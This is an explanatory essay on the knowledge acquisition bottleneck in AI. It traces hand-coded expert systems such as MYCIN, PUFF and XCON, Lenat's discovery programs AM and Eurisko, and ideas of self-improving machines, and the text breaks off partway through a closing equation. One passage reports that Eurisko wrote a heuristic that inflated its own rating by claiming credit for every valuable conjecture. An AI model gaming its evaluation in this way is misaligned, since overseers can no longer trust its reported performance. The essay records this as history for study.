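# The knowledge acquisition bottleneck and the shift from hand-coded knowledge to learning from data

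## What the knowledge acquisition bottleneck is and why it matters

The knowledge acquisition bottleneck is the limit on a computer program's knowledge and abilities that arises because people are slow to encode facts and rules by hand. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum named the problem. Builders of artificial intelligence (AI) encountered it in the 1970s and 1980s, when many of the field's best programs relied on specialist knowledge that people had written in by hand. These programs worked well only where someone had written good rules. Each new rule took an expert's time and usually a programmer's too, so the programs improved only as fast as people could add rules.

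Most AI systems now learn from data instead of relying on people to enter facts by hand. A chatbot, for example, can learn the capital of Peru because the fact appears many times in the text its developers train it on. This change affects where a machine's knowledge comes from, how fast it can arrive, and whether the machine can speed up the supply itself. The last of these matters most for the prospect of AI that improves AI. If people must supply every fact, a machine's knowledge can grow only as fast as they work, but a machine that can find or produce knowledge for itself might learn faster, and might use what it has learned to learn faster still.

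### Knowledge written in by hand

An expert system is a program that applies substantial knowledge of a particular field to a problem (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, *Expert Systems*, 1986). It stores that knowledge as rules and facts, and handles problems that would otherwise go to a human expert. The first expert system, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), was DENDRAL, which a Stanford team developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It worked out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements, chiefly from the mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces.

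A car that will not start is a more everyday example. A mechanic might offer the rule "if the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat", and another, "if the battery is flat, then try jump leads". These rules and the facts about the car make up the knowledge base, the program's explicit store of information. A separate part of the program, the inference procedure, does the reasoning. It can start from the facts, find a rule whose "if" part they satisfy, add the "then" part to the knowledge base, and repeat. It can also start from a suspected conclusion, such as a flat battery, and work back to the evidence that would support it. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this method under its usual name, backward chaining.

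The inference procedure contains nothing about cars, so it can sort rashes if a dermatologist's rules replace the mechanic's. The program's abilities therefore depend heavily on its knowledge base. King credits DENDRAL with establishing that general reasoning machinery was not enough without extensive, carefully structured knowledge of the field. Knowledge engineers acquired that knowledge by interviewing experts and turning their answers into rules. These rules made bad answers much easier to fix, because an engineer could look up the rule responsible and correct it.

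### Knowledge taken from data

In machine learning, people write a procedure that adjusts a program to fit data, and the adjustment determines the program's detailed behaviour. To build a junk mail filter, for example, a programmer could list suspicious phrases by hand, or could collect ten thousand messages that users have already marked as junk or not junk and use the procedure to find which words distinguish the two. The marked messages are labelled data, which means examples to which a person has attached the right answer. People still have to do the labelling, but it is easier than writing rules, because someone who could never state a general rule for recognising junk mail can usually recognise a piece of it.

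A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, of which there may be billions. Training feeds in an example, compares the output with the target, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer, and repeats this with the next example.

A language model is a network that assigns probabilities to sequences of text. The examples it learns from consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "apple" as a single token and "un", "believ", "able" as three. The model receives the tokens so far and produces a probability for every token that might come next. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) describes training as adjusting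 the network's numbers to make the true next token as probable as possible. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines the usual measure of error as the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01, and training corrects the second error much more strongly.

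This is a case of self-supervised learning, training in which the targets come from the data itself. If the last word of "she put the kettle on and waited for the water to boil" is hidden, the exercise is to predict it, and the hidden word is the answer, so nobody has to label anything. Any text that people have written can supply such exercises. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, consists of working through an enormous number of them.

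The knowledge ends up spread across the weights, so the builders can't look up a line and correct it as a knowledge engineer could. Further training can also damage what the model learned earlier. A model that has learned to follow instructions may then do worse on a mathematical task it used to manage. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* calls this effect catastrophic forgetting.

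### Turing's estimate

The earliest estimate of the work needed to program a mind by hand predates expert systems. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Near the end of the paper, he asked how a machine could be prepared to play it. He did not expect hardware to be the obstacle. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favoured the lower figures and thought most of the capacity was used for visual memories. He said he would be surprised if satisfactory play, at least against a blind man, required more than 10^9 digits. He put the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at 2 × 10^9. The task was thus to write something half the size of that encyclopaedia, or about 125 megabytes.

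Turing reckoned that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he wrote, about sixty workers could perhaps finish in fifty years of steady work, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Working every day of the year, they would produce 60,000 digits a day and 1.095 billion in fifty years, which agrees with his figure for the imitation game. At 300 working days a year, the total drops to 900 million. The calculation also assumes that the workers already know what to write, and allows no time for finding out.

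Turing concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind, then educating it, instead of writing the adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so would be easy to program. He guessed that educating it would take about as much work as bringing up a human child. If his figures were right, the human labour would fall from 3,000 worker-years to roughly one upbringing, plus the work of finding a child machine worth educating. He expected the first attempts at finding one to fail. The experimenter would have to try one design, see how well it learned, and try another. The process would resemble evolution but be faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would cure it.

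Turing also saw that the method of teaching limits how fast a machine can learn. If a teacher can only reward and punish, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Turing gave the example of a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, is hit for every wrong guess, and ends up very sore. He therefore wanted the teacher to also have a language for giving the machine orders and facts. He had taught a simple machine a few things himself, but reported that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

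Turing also predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. Levine (2026) similarly writes in *Math for AI safety* that the engineers who design today's systems often cannot follow how the systems arrive at an answer, except by reading the text they produce while working on it.

### Machines that build better machines

In the same pages Turing discussed the objection, which he attributed to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He compared an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile. The disturbance dies away in a small pile, but in one above the critical size it multiplies until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few are supercritical and respond with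 a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

Suppose each idea leads on average to m further ideas. One idea from outside then produces 1 + m + m² + … ideas in all. If m is below one, this sum equals 1/(1 − m), so the total is two ideas when m is 0.5 and ten when m is 0.9. At the threshold of m = 1 and above, the sum has no limit.

Fifteen years later I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, gave the idea of the supercritical machine its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026),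 a sceptical essay on current AI, opens with this passage, a sign of how long it has remained influential.

Good (1965) starts his argument from a machine that already surpasses people, and his definition does not say how the machine acquired the knowledge to do so. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he guesses that the first such machine will contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he leaves the design of all later ones to the machines themselves.

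In a self-improvement loop, AI systems do the work that makes the next AI systems better, as a lathe can cut the parts for a more accurate lathe. An intelligence explosion is a self-improvement loop that accelerates until machine ability far exceeds human ability. A loop can run for a long time without becoming an intelligence explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

Loops of the first sort already exist. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that leading companies were using their own AI systems to speed up research and development, so that each generation contributes to the next. By November 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute was describing AI agents that write code, repair research infrastructure, run experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas.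 People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the institute's *Technical primer*, which reserves the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no human intervention. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, uses the phrase more broadly, for gains that strengthen a system's capacity to make further gains. His survey found systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but it found no studies that establish reliable acceleration.

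### The sceptical argument

The slow growth of expert systems gives a sceptic reason to doubt that machines of that kind could ever accelerate in this way. Stripped down, the argument runs:

1. A program's competence depends on how much it knows.
2. Knowledge enters the program only when a person encodes it.
3. People encode knowledge at a roughly fixed rate.

Conclusion: the program cannot accelerate its own growth.

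The first premise, that a program must know a great deal about its world to do a complex task well, generalises the experience with DENDRAL. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat calls it the Knowledge Principle and counts it among the major findings of AI. But Lenat did not share the sceptic's conclusion, because he and Feigenbaum expected that a program given enough knowledge by hand would cross a threshold and then learn more and more for itself. The third premise is the one in Turing's calculation. A person writes a thousand digits a day however much the machine already contains, though a project can make its knowledge base grow faster by hiring more people.

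The second premise needs some qualification, because an expert system adds to its own store whenever it infers a conclusion. Some had a component for this purpose. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* describes one that files solved cases in the knowledge base, but still concludes that expert systems could not learn from data on their own, since human designers had to supply both the data and the rules. Turing's pile makes the sceptic's point exact. Suppose people enter r facts a year, and each fact leads by inference to m others on average, with m below one. The store then grows by r/(1 − m) facts a year, which is more than r but is the same amount every year. To speed up, the machine would have to raise m to one or beyond, or raise r by finding facts that nobody had typed in. The sceptic holds that a program that relies on people for its facts can do neither, because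 it runs out of useful consequences to infer and then needs a person to supply the next fact.

The conclusion is only about acceleration; a hand-fed program may still become very good, given enough patient people. It also applies only to machines for which all three premises hold, and researchers later attacked the second. King describes an early example, Meta-DENDRAL, a companion program to DENDRAL that learned rules for interpreting mass spectra from examples. Later researchers built programs that gathered facts from web pages, then networks that trained on raw text, then systems that learn from answers a computer can check. As the methods changed, the dispute moved from encoding facts to exercising judgment. Writing in November 2026, Salvaggio borrows from a recent technical paper the idea that every improvement loop amounts to a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgment.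 He doubts that present systems can generate such signals equally well for every part of the work.

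## How experts' knowledge was written into rules, and what it cost

PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease, is a good example for judging how slowly people encode knowledge, because its builders counted the hours. A Stanford group built it with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, and *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes the work from the first case to the final test.

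PUFF had to write the same kind of report as a physiologist at the centre's laboratory. There, a patient breathed in and out through a tube while an instrument recorded the flow and volume of air. The physiologist read the measurements alongside the patient's age, smoking history and similar facts, then reported to the referring doctor whether the lungs were diseased, whether the airways were obstructed, the lungs restricted or both, how severe the problem was, and which disease was likely.

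The knowledge engineers began with one expert physiologist and a hundred past cases, chosen to cover the range of diseases. They turned what the expert told them into if-then rules, added the rules to the program and ran it on more cases. Some of its diagnoses were wrong, though they followed logically from rules already in the program. This sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated the expert. The engineers and the expert worked through the gaps and contradictions until they had removed most of them. By then they had 55 rules, which, according to Feigenbaum, were not in any medical textbook.

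One of these, Rule 31, has four conditions. The patient's airways must be at least mildly obstructed, and the passage of gas from lungs to blood must be at least mildly impaired. Total lung capacity must be at least 110 per cent of the prediction, and the share of that capacity still filled with air after a full breath out must exceed its prediction by at least 10 points. If all four hold, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.9, that the obstruction is emphysema. One patient in Feigenbaum's paper had been referred with a diagnosis of bronchitis and had smoked the equivalent of a pack of cigarettes a day for 48 years. Lung capacity was 127 per cent of the prediction, and the share left after breathing out was 21 points above its prediction. The other two conditions also held, so PUFF reported a mixture of bronchitis and emphysema.

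The engineers then tested PUFF on 150 cases they had not used to write the rules. It agreed with expert readings in roughly 90 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the disease and on whether a difference of one grade of severity counted as a match. Agreeing with a physiologist is a slightly weaker standard than diagnosing the patient correctly. The whole job took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. Each rule therefore took less than one hour of the expert's time and less than 15 hours of engineering, assuming a 40-hour week.

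### Chains of rules and degrees of certainty

PUFF took little work to build, partly because its engineers reused the inference procedure of an existing program, MYCIN, and replaced its medical rules with their own. MYCIN diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs for them. Edward Shortliffe had developed it for his doctorate with infectious disease specialists at Stanford's medical school.

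MYCIN uses backward chaining. To identify an organism, it collects the rules whose "then" part concerns identity and checks their conditions one at a time. The doctor can type in some answers directly, such as the result of the Gram stain, a standard laboratory test that sorts bacteria into two groups. For other conditions, MYCIN looks for further rules that would supply the answer. In a consultation that Feigenbaum reproduces, the program had to establish how the organism responds to oxygen. A further rule gave a certainty of 0.8 that it could grow with or without oxygen and 0.2 that it grew only without it. The next question to the doctor was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed "why", and the program displayed the rule it was working on and the conditions already met.

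The decimals are certainty factors, which express how strongly the expert trusts a rule. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, the standard formula for combining them is

a + b(1 − a).

When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties a and b, the second adds a fraction b of the gap between a and full certainty. One MYCIN rule covers gram-negative, rod-shaped bacteria cultured from the blood of a patient with weakened defences, and gives a certainty of 0.6 that the species is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Another covers gram-negative rods that grow with or without oxygen, in an infection caught outside hospital, and gives 0.1 for the same species. If both rules apply, the combined certainty is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.64, whichever rule is applied first. A rule adds less if one of its conditions is uncertain. If the oxygen condition has a certainty of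 only 0.8 and the others are certain, the second rule's 0.1 falls to 0.08 and the total to 0.632.

Feigenbaum called the scheme ad hoc and thought it mattered more that doctors found it natural than that it was rigorous. But the formula treats each rule as separate evidence, so two rules at 0.6 that rest on the same symptom combine to give 0.84, even though they reflect only one piece of evidence. Anyone adding a rule therefore has to know what the existing rules cover. Still, in a preliminary evaluation outside the clinic, most of the expert judges rated MYCIN's decisions the same as their own or equally good in 90 per cent of cases.

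DENDRAL, an older Stanford program for working out molecular structures, used a different kind of rule. Each rule described an arrangement of atoms, which bonds would break in a mass spectrometer, and how probable the break was. The program looked for patterns in the data, generated the molecules that fitted them, predicted a spectrum for each, and ranked the molecules by how well the predictions matched the real spectrum. For one amine, its knowledge of mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million candidates. When its builders added a simple set of rules for nuclear magnetic resonance data, only the correct candidate remained.

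The DENDRAL team moved to rules to make the program easier to maintain. Around 1967 they were adding new chemistry so quickly that, by Feigenbaum's account, the program was about to become too rigid to change easily. Rules kept it flexible because each one was small enough to change separately and large enough to mean something to a chemist.

### Why the rules came slowly

By 1977, Feigenbaum was calling the acquisition of specialist knowledge "the bottleneck problem" when he explained why his group had built META-DENDRAL to learn rules from examples. In 1980 he called it the critical bottleneck in artificial intelligence. He compared the usual method to a cottage industry, in which one computer scientist sat with one expert and painstakingly drew out rules of thumb, and he wanted more automatic methods to replace it. His complaint reflected several difficulties, not all of which have the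 same solution.

Experts cannot fully state what they know. Feigenbaum distinguished the facts of a field, which its members share and print in textbooks, from the rules of good judgement and good guessing that practitioners learn through experience. He wrote in the 1977 paper that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and cited as evidence the resemblance of doctorates and medical internships to an apprenticeship under a master. Careful questioning could bring this knowledge out, but only by working through many specific problems, which is why PUFF needed a hundred cases.

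Bobrow and colleagues found the same thing in industry and advised watching experts solve problems instead of asking them to describe how they do it. At Xerox, the builders of Pride, a program to help design the paper path inside copiers, wrote down more than 20 closely typed pages of design knowledge, with over 100 pages of appendices, before writing any code. The engineers then tried to design new paper paths by following the document exactly, which exposed steps the experts had been taking without mentioning them. Even a well-stated rule may reflect only one expert's way of working. The oil services company Schlumberger discovered late in the development of its dipmeter advisor, which interpreted measurements from boreholes, that its first expert worked very differently from many of his colleagues.

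Rules also interact, so a rule that is sensible alone can produce a bad answer when combined with others, as PUFF's expert found. The 55 rules in PUFF form 1,485 pairs, and a program with 6,200 rules has about 19 million. Most of those pairs don't interact, but somebody must know which ones do. That work grows faster than the number of rules, so writing the next rule tends to get harder as the knowledge base grows.

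The subject matter can change while engineers are still writing the rules. Xerox spent three months on DARN, a prototype meant to help technicians diagnose faults in a troublesome computer disk with several controller boards. By the time work resumed after a three-month pause, the company had replaced the disk with a model that had only one board. Technicians could simply swap that board, so the rules were worthless.

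The last difficulty is that expert systems tend to fail abruptly outside the cases their rules cover. MYCIN links symptoms to diseases but has no model of how a disease causes a symptom, so it cannot reason further when its rules do not fit. Bobrow and colleagues observed that systems of this type often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge. A physician who meets an unfamiliar illness can reason from physiology or refer the patient elsewhere. DENDRAL matched expert chemists only on the few families of molecules for which it had specialist rules, and its builders could extend it to another family only through another round of knowledge engineering.

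### Keeping XCON up to date

The best-known figures for upkeep come from the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its customers ordered machines with around 90 components each, and somebody had to check that every order was complete and the parts would fit together. In 1978, after three failed attempts to automate the task, DEC began working on it with John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University. The group's program was called R1, and DEC later renamed it XCON.

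XCON's first prototype, tested in 1980, had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. Bobrow and colleagues reported that by 1986 the system had about 3,500 rules and had taken more than 50 person-years of work. That is at most about 55 new rules per person-year, or roughly one a week, whereas PUFF's engineers had managed nearly three a week. The comparison is rough, since DEC's total also includes work on interfaces, testing and a rewrite for speed, but it is consistent with large rule sets being harder to extend. Somewhat less than 40 per cent of the new rules made major refinements to what XCON already did, and another 10 per cent made minor ones. About 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer, and the remaining 15 per cent enlarged the task, for example to include laying out cables.

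XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, and about half of them changed every year, according to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language designed for easier maintenance.

A rate of change like that strengthens the sceptical argument, because revising old rules leaves less time to write new ones. Suppose a team can write or revise w rules a year, and a fraction d of the N rules in the program needs revision each year. The team can then add w − dN new rules a year, which falls to zero when N reaches w/d. If d is one half, the team can maintain at most twice as many rules as it can write or revise in a year. To keep 6,200 rules current, it must revise 3,100 a year, or about a dozen every working day. Many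 revisions are surely quicker than writing a rule from scratch, which raises the limit. But on these assumptions, a hand-coded program in a changing field eventually stops growing, instead of growing at a steady rate, unless the team grows too.

XCON was nonetheless a commercial success. It handled more than 97 per cent of orders for DEC's VAX-11 computers, and Bobrow and colleagues heard that it was repaying its development cost every few months. Middlesex University's teaching notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, report that it had handled 80,000 orders by 1986 and was saving an estimated $25 million a year.

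Expert systems could succeed despite the bottleneck because many useful jobs are narrow. A narrow job may need only tens of rules, as PUFF did, or fewer than a thousand, as the first version of R1 did. Bobrow and colleagues recommended tasks that take an expert an hour or two, come up routinely and require little common sense. For such a task, a company could estimate in advance what it would cost to acquire the knowledge, and could often recover that cost.

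In *Tiger in a Cage*, Feigenbaum (1993) credited deployed expert systems with speeding up professional work by factors of ten to several hundred. He was puzzled that industry had adopted them slowly, at a "linear" pace when he might have hoped for an exponential one, and he left the cause open. One possible cause is that each new system needed its own interviews with experts. PUFF reused MYCIN's reasoning procedure but none of its medical knowledge, so its builders saved work on software but still had to do all the interviews. If the hundredth product needs about as much expert time as the first, the industry will find it hard to grow exponentially.

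### The price of a textbook page

Vulcan, the investment company of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, started Project Halo to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions across the sciences and explain its answers. In a six-month pilot that began in 2002, three teams each encoded part of an introductory chemistry syllabus, about 70 textbook pages. One team came from Cycorp, the company behind the giant hand-built knowledge base Cyc. The systems were tested on related questions from the Advanced Placement exam, a college-level test for American school pupils. Specialists first had to translate every question into formal logic. The systems answered between 30 and 50 per cent of the questions, according to *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010).

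In 2004 the encoding cost about $10,000 a page, according to Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*. At that price the 70 pages cost about $700,000, and a thousand-page textbook would cost $10 million. The work was also difficult because the people who could write the logic did not know enough chemistry to structure it well, and the chemists did not know the logic.

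Vulcan then let the scientists enter the knowledge themselves through a system called AURA, which gave them an electronic copy of the textbook and a screen for drawing concepts as diagrams. To describe a cell, a biologist drew a node labelled "eukaryotic cell" and linked it to a nucleus and a membrane, and AURA turned the drawing into logical rules. It also inferred details a scientist was likely to omit. If a chemist declared that two water molecules in a diagram were the same molecule, AURA treated their hydrogen ions as the same too. These inferences were not logically valid, but Gunning and colleagues found that they were seldom wrong. A scientist with a graduate degree needed about 20 hours of training to use the system.

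Xconomy reported that by 2008 Vulcan's contractors had cut the cost a hundredfold, to $100 a page. However, a page in AURA held less than a page of the book. The designers provided for concepts, equations, diagrams and tables, which they expected to help answer about half of the exam questions, but they had not yet built the part for diagrams. Knowledge engineers also still supplied the library of general notions, such as attaching and penetrating, that the scientists started from. The designers deliberately left out automatic reading of the textbook because they did not expect any such technique to capture the text in enough detail.

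### Tools for finding and repairing faults

Other tools helped experts repair the rules. TEIRESIAS, which Randall Davis built around MYCIN for his doctorate, started from a diagnosis that the expert thought was wrong. It led the expert back through the chain of rules to the faulty step in the reasoning, helped to change the rule responsible or add a missing one, and ran the case again. It could also use patterns in the existing rules to suggest what a new rule might need to contain. When a doctor asked why MYCIN had not considered streptococcus, for example, the tool could point to a rule that required a round organism and to the earlier finding that this one was rod-shaped. Feigenbaum considered such explanations the most powerful means his group had for debugging a knowledge base. They made faults much quicker to find but helped less with the side effects of a repair, since a changed rule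 might produce wrong answers in cases that had previously come out right.

Paul Compton and R. Jansen addressed those side effects in 1988 with ripple-down rules, a method that grew out of maintaining an expert system for thyroid tests. They thought that experts asked for a rule make up a justification that fits the case in front of them, rather than report how they reached the answer. Their method therefore stores each correction in the context where it arose.

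A rule might conclude that a car with dim headlights and an engine that won't turn over has a flat battery. A mechanic finds that one such car has a good battery but corroded terminals, and enters an exception, "if the terminals are corroded, clean them". The program checks for the exception only after the original rule has fired, so it cannot affect a diagnosis of worn brakes. Before accepting the exception, the program also tests it against earlier cases that the original rule got right. If one of those cars had corroded terminals as well as a flat battery, the mechanic has to find a feature that distinguishes the two cars.

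The mechanic can do all this without knowing the other rules or employing a knowledge engineer, which removes much of the work caused by interaction. But the knowledge base may end up storing the same fact in several places, because an exception stored under one rule doesn't apply to another rule that needs it. And an exception still can't be added until someone who knows better comes across a wrong answer.

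## The argument that a machine fed by hand cannot improve itself

If people can add rules only slowly, one remedy is a program that finds the rules itself. Douglas Lenat built two such programs, AM and Eurisko, in the 1970s and early 1980s. Both made discoveries but ran into limits. Lenat eventually concluded that people would have to hand-code a great deal of knowledge into a machine before it could learn much for itself.

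### AM and its agenda

AM, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford in 1976, explored elementary mathematics by defining concepts, collecting examples and proposing conjectures, but it could not prove anything. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) describes AM's 115 starting concepts, which included sets, lists and equality but not numbers or arithmetic. Each concept had 25 slots for information such as its definition, examples and worth, and most of the slots were empty.

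Each of the program's basic tasks was to fill in one slot of one concept, and it had some 2,000 such tasks to choose from at the start. About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, narrowed the choice. AM kept an agenda, a list of tasks in order of priority, and a task could join the list only if a heuristic supplied a reason for it. Each reason had a number, and these numbers determined the task's priority. AM took the top task, gathered the heuristics attached to the task's concept and to more general concepts, and ran those that applied. These heuristics could fill in the slot, define a new concept or add tasks to the agenda.

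One of AM's early tasks was to find examples of equal lists. It compared 242 random pairs and found only two that matched. A heuristic for tests that nearly always fail then added a task to find a looser test, which might be more interesting. The task's priority was 120, the ratio of failures to successes (240 to 2). When AM reached the task, it produced several looser definitions of equality, including one that tested only whether two lists had the same length.

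This led AM to numbers, by a step that Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt AM at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains in *Discovery Systems* (1987). AM replaced every element of a list with the same token, so that all lists of three elements became identical, and Lenat named the results "Numbers". AM went on to multiplication and divisors. A heuristic for examining extreme cases led it to look for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors, one with a single divisor (the number 1), and 24 with exactly two, which were primes. It later conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way.

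In an hour of computer time, AM carried out 200 tasks and tripled its stock of concepts. Lenat counted half of the new ones as losers and half of the rest as marginal, leaving nearly 60 good ones.

AM kept adding concepts, but its heuristics stayed the same. One heuristic treated the union of two sets as interesting if it had properties that neither set had. AM applied this to addition and searched for primes p, q and r, with p + q = r, where r had properties that p and q lacked. The search was unproductive because the sum of two odd primes is even and so cannot be prime, which means p or q has to be 2. AM had no heuristics about odd and even numbers to reveal this.

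In a 1979 draft, *AM article for AI Handbook*, Lenat wrote that AM's main deficiency was its lack of heuristics for creating and modifying heuristics. He also observed that a person could teach AM a concept in a couple of hours, while AM would probably need much longer to discover and master it. He thought adding knowledge by hand was almost always the better choice.

### Eurisko

Lenat designed Eurisko to find the missing heuristics. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), he wrote that the bottleneck was especially narrow in new fields with no experts yet. He hoped programs might eventually learn some of the necessary heuristics themselves.

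Eurisko stored each heuristic as a concept with slots, so one heuristic could modify another. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes a heuristic labelled H12, which had often succeeded. Eurisko applied a second heuristic, which was to generalise anything that often succeeded, and made a copy of H12 with "or" in place of "and" in its conditions. The copy came up for consideration more often but was no more useful. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against making that substitution in a heuristic's conditions.

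Eurisko had its most striking success in the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, a wargame in which players designed space fleets under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. Eurisko then simulated battles between fleets, proposed design rules that would have favoured each winner, and checked them against earlier battles. Most human players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won the American national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

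Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent. He had reviewed its output after every twelve hours or so of running, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. Many of its discoveries were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit left 100.

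Eurisko did less well at improving itself. Lenat had represented its control procedure as concepts so that the program could rewrite it, but the attempts always produced bugs. One new heuristic got almost the highest possible rating because it added its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable conjecture. Lenat finally had to protect a small part of the code from modification. In about 500 hours on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had needed.

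### Competing explanations

Lenat's 1983 explanation was about how the programs represented knowledge. AM defined each concept with a short program in Lisp, a programming language closely related to mathematics, and a small change to a definition often produced another sensible concept. For instance, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. Such changes succeeded less often as the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Heuristics were harder to change successfully because the code for some of them ran to more than a page. Lenat got better results after he divided heuristics into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3.

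Other researchers found it hard to tell what had made AM work. In *AM* (1984), Ritchie and Hanna used the program as a case study of a wider fault in the field, which was that researchers built impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They found AM's techniques somewhat obscure. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown wrote that AM was limited because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. They said it had seemed simple to add the study of heuristics as one more field for AM to explore.

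Haase's account of the discovery of numbers shows why the criticism mattered. AM had produced only strings of identical tokens, and Lenat connected them with the idea of number by naming them. The procedure that made the strings could not do anything further with them, so AM used it only once, and the idea could not sustain a chain reaction like the one in Turing's atomic pile. Haase concluded that discovery stalls unless each new concept can be used to produce more.

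By 1987, Lenat had come to believe that AM and Eurisko stalled because they lacked knowledge. He and Feigenbaum wrote that year that the programs probably had enough methods, and compared them to a campfire that dies out because it is small and too far from the trees to start a major blaze.

Nobody had properly tested these explanations against each other. In 1987 Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because no follow-up studies had established why it succeeded and failed. A direct test would run the same program with different amounts of starting knowledge. Lenat did something similar when he added geometric concepts to AM, which then found notions such as parallel lines and similar triangles, along with many implausible conjectures. That result supports the 1987 explanation, but it also fits Haase's, because new concepts give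 a stalled program more to combine.

### Three ways of learning

Lenat and Feigenbaum argued from their Knowledge Principle that learning, like other tasks, requires knowledge. They called the consequence a Catch 22: a system that starts out knowing little should not "expect to learn a lot quickly", because it has no good way to tell which new generalisations are worth keeping.

They added a Breadth Hypothesis, which holds that to cope with unexpected situations, a system must be able to fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies with distant subjects. For example, a program that knows only about skin diseases might decide that an old car with reddish spots has measles.

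Their 1987 paper includes a graph of how fast a system can learn against how much it already knows. It has three curves:

- Hand-coding stays roughly level. It may slow down as related entries become harder to find, or speed up as people copy and edit existing entries.
- Learning through language, by reading or conversation, becomes faster than rediscovering things once the system is fluent.
- Learning by discovery starts out almost flat and gets faster as knowledge accumulates.

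A vertical line on the graph, F, marks the frontier of what humanity already knows. Hand-coding and learning from other people both fall to zero there, because nobody can supply the next fact, and only discovery continues. Lenat and Feigenbaum put every program written by then, including AM and Eurisko, at the far left of the graph. They did not know whether discovery would speed up or slow down beyond F.

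The graph suggested a research programme in three stages. People would first build a large, broad knowledge base by hand. The system would then learn mainly by reading and by absorbing databases, and would finally do its own research. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the first two stages might each take about a decade.

They estimated that the first stage would require just under a million frames, or structured descriptions of concepts, and would take two person-centuries and $50 million. They based the number of frames partly on the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's estimate that people form about four long-term memories an hour, which comes to 800,000 memories over the roughly 200,000 hours between birth and the age of 21.

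A million frames in 200 person-years is 5,000 per person per year, while XCON's builders managed at most about 55 rules per person per year. A frame differs from a rule, and copying entries would save time, but the plan still depended on working much faster than earlier projects had. Lenat and Feigenbaum considered the evidence for the Knowledge Principle overwhelming but had only a "moderate basis" for the three stages, and less still for finishing them by the end of the twentieth century. Lenat's own attempt, the Cyc project, involved decades of hand-coding.

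### A simple model of the crossover point

A simple equation, offered here only as an illustration, shows how human encoding and self-learning might combine:

dK/dt = h + rK

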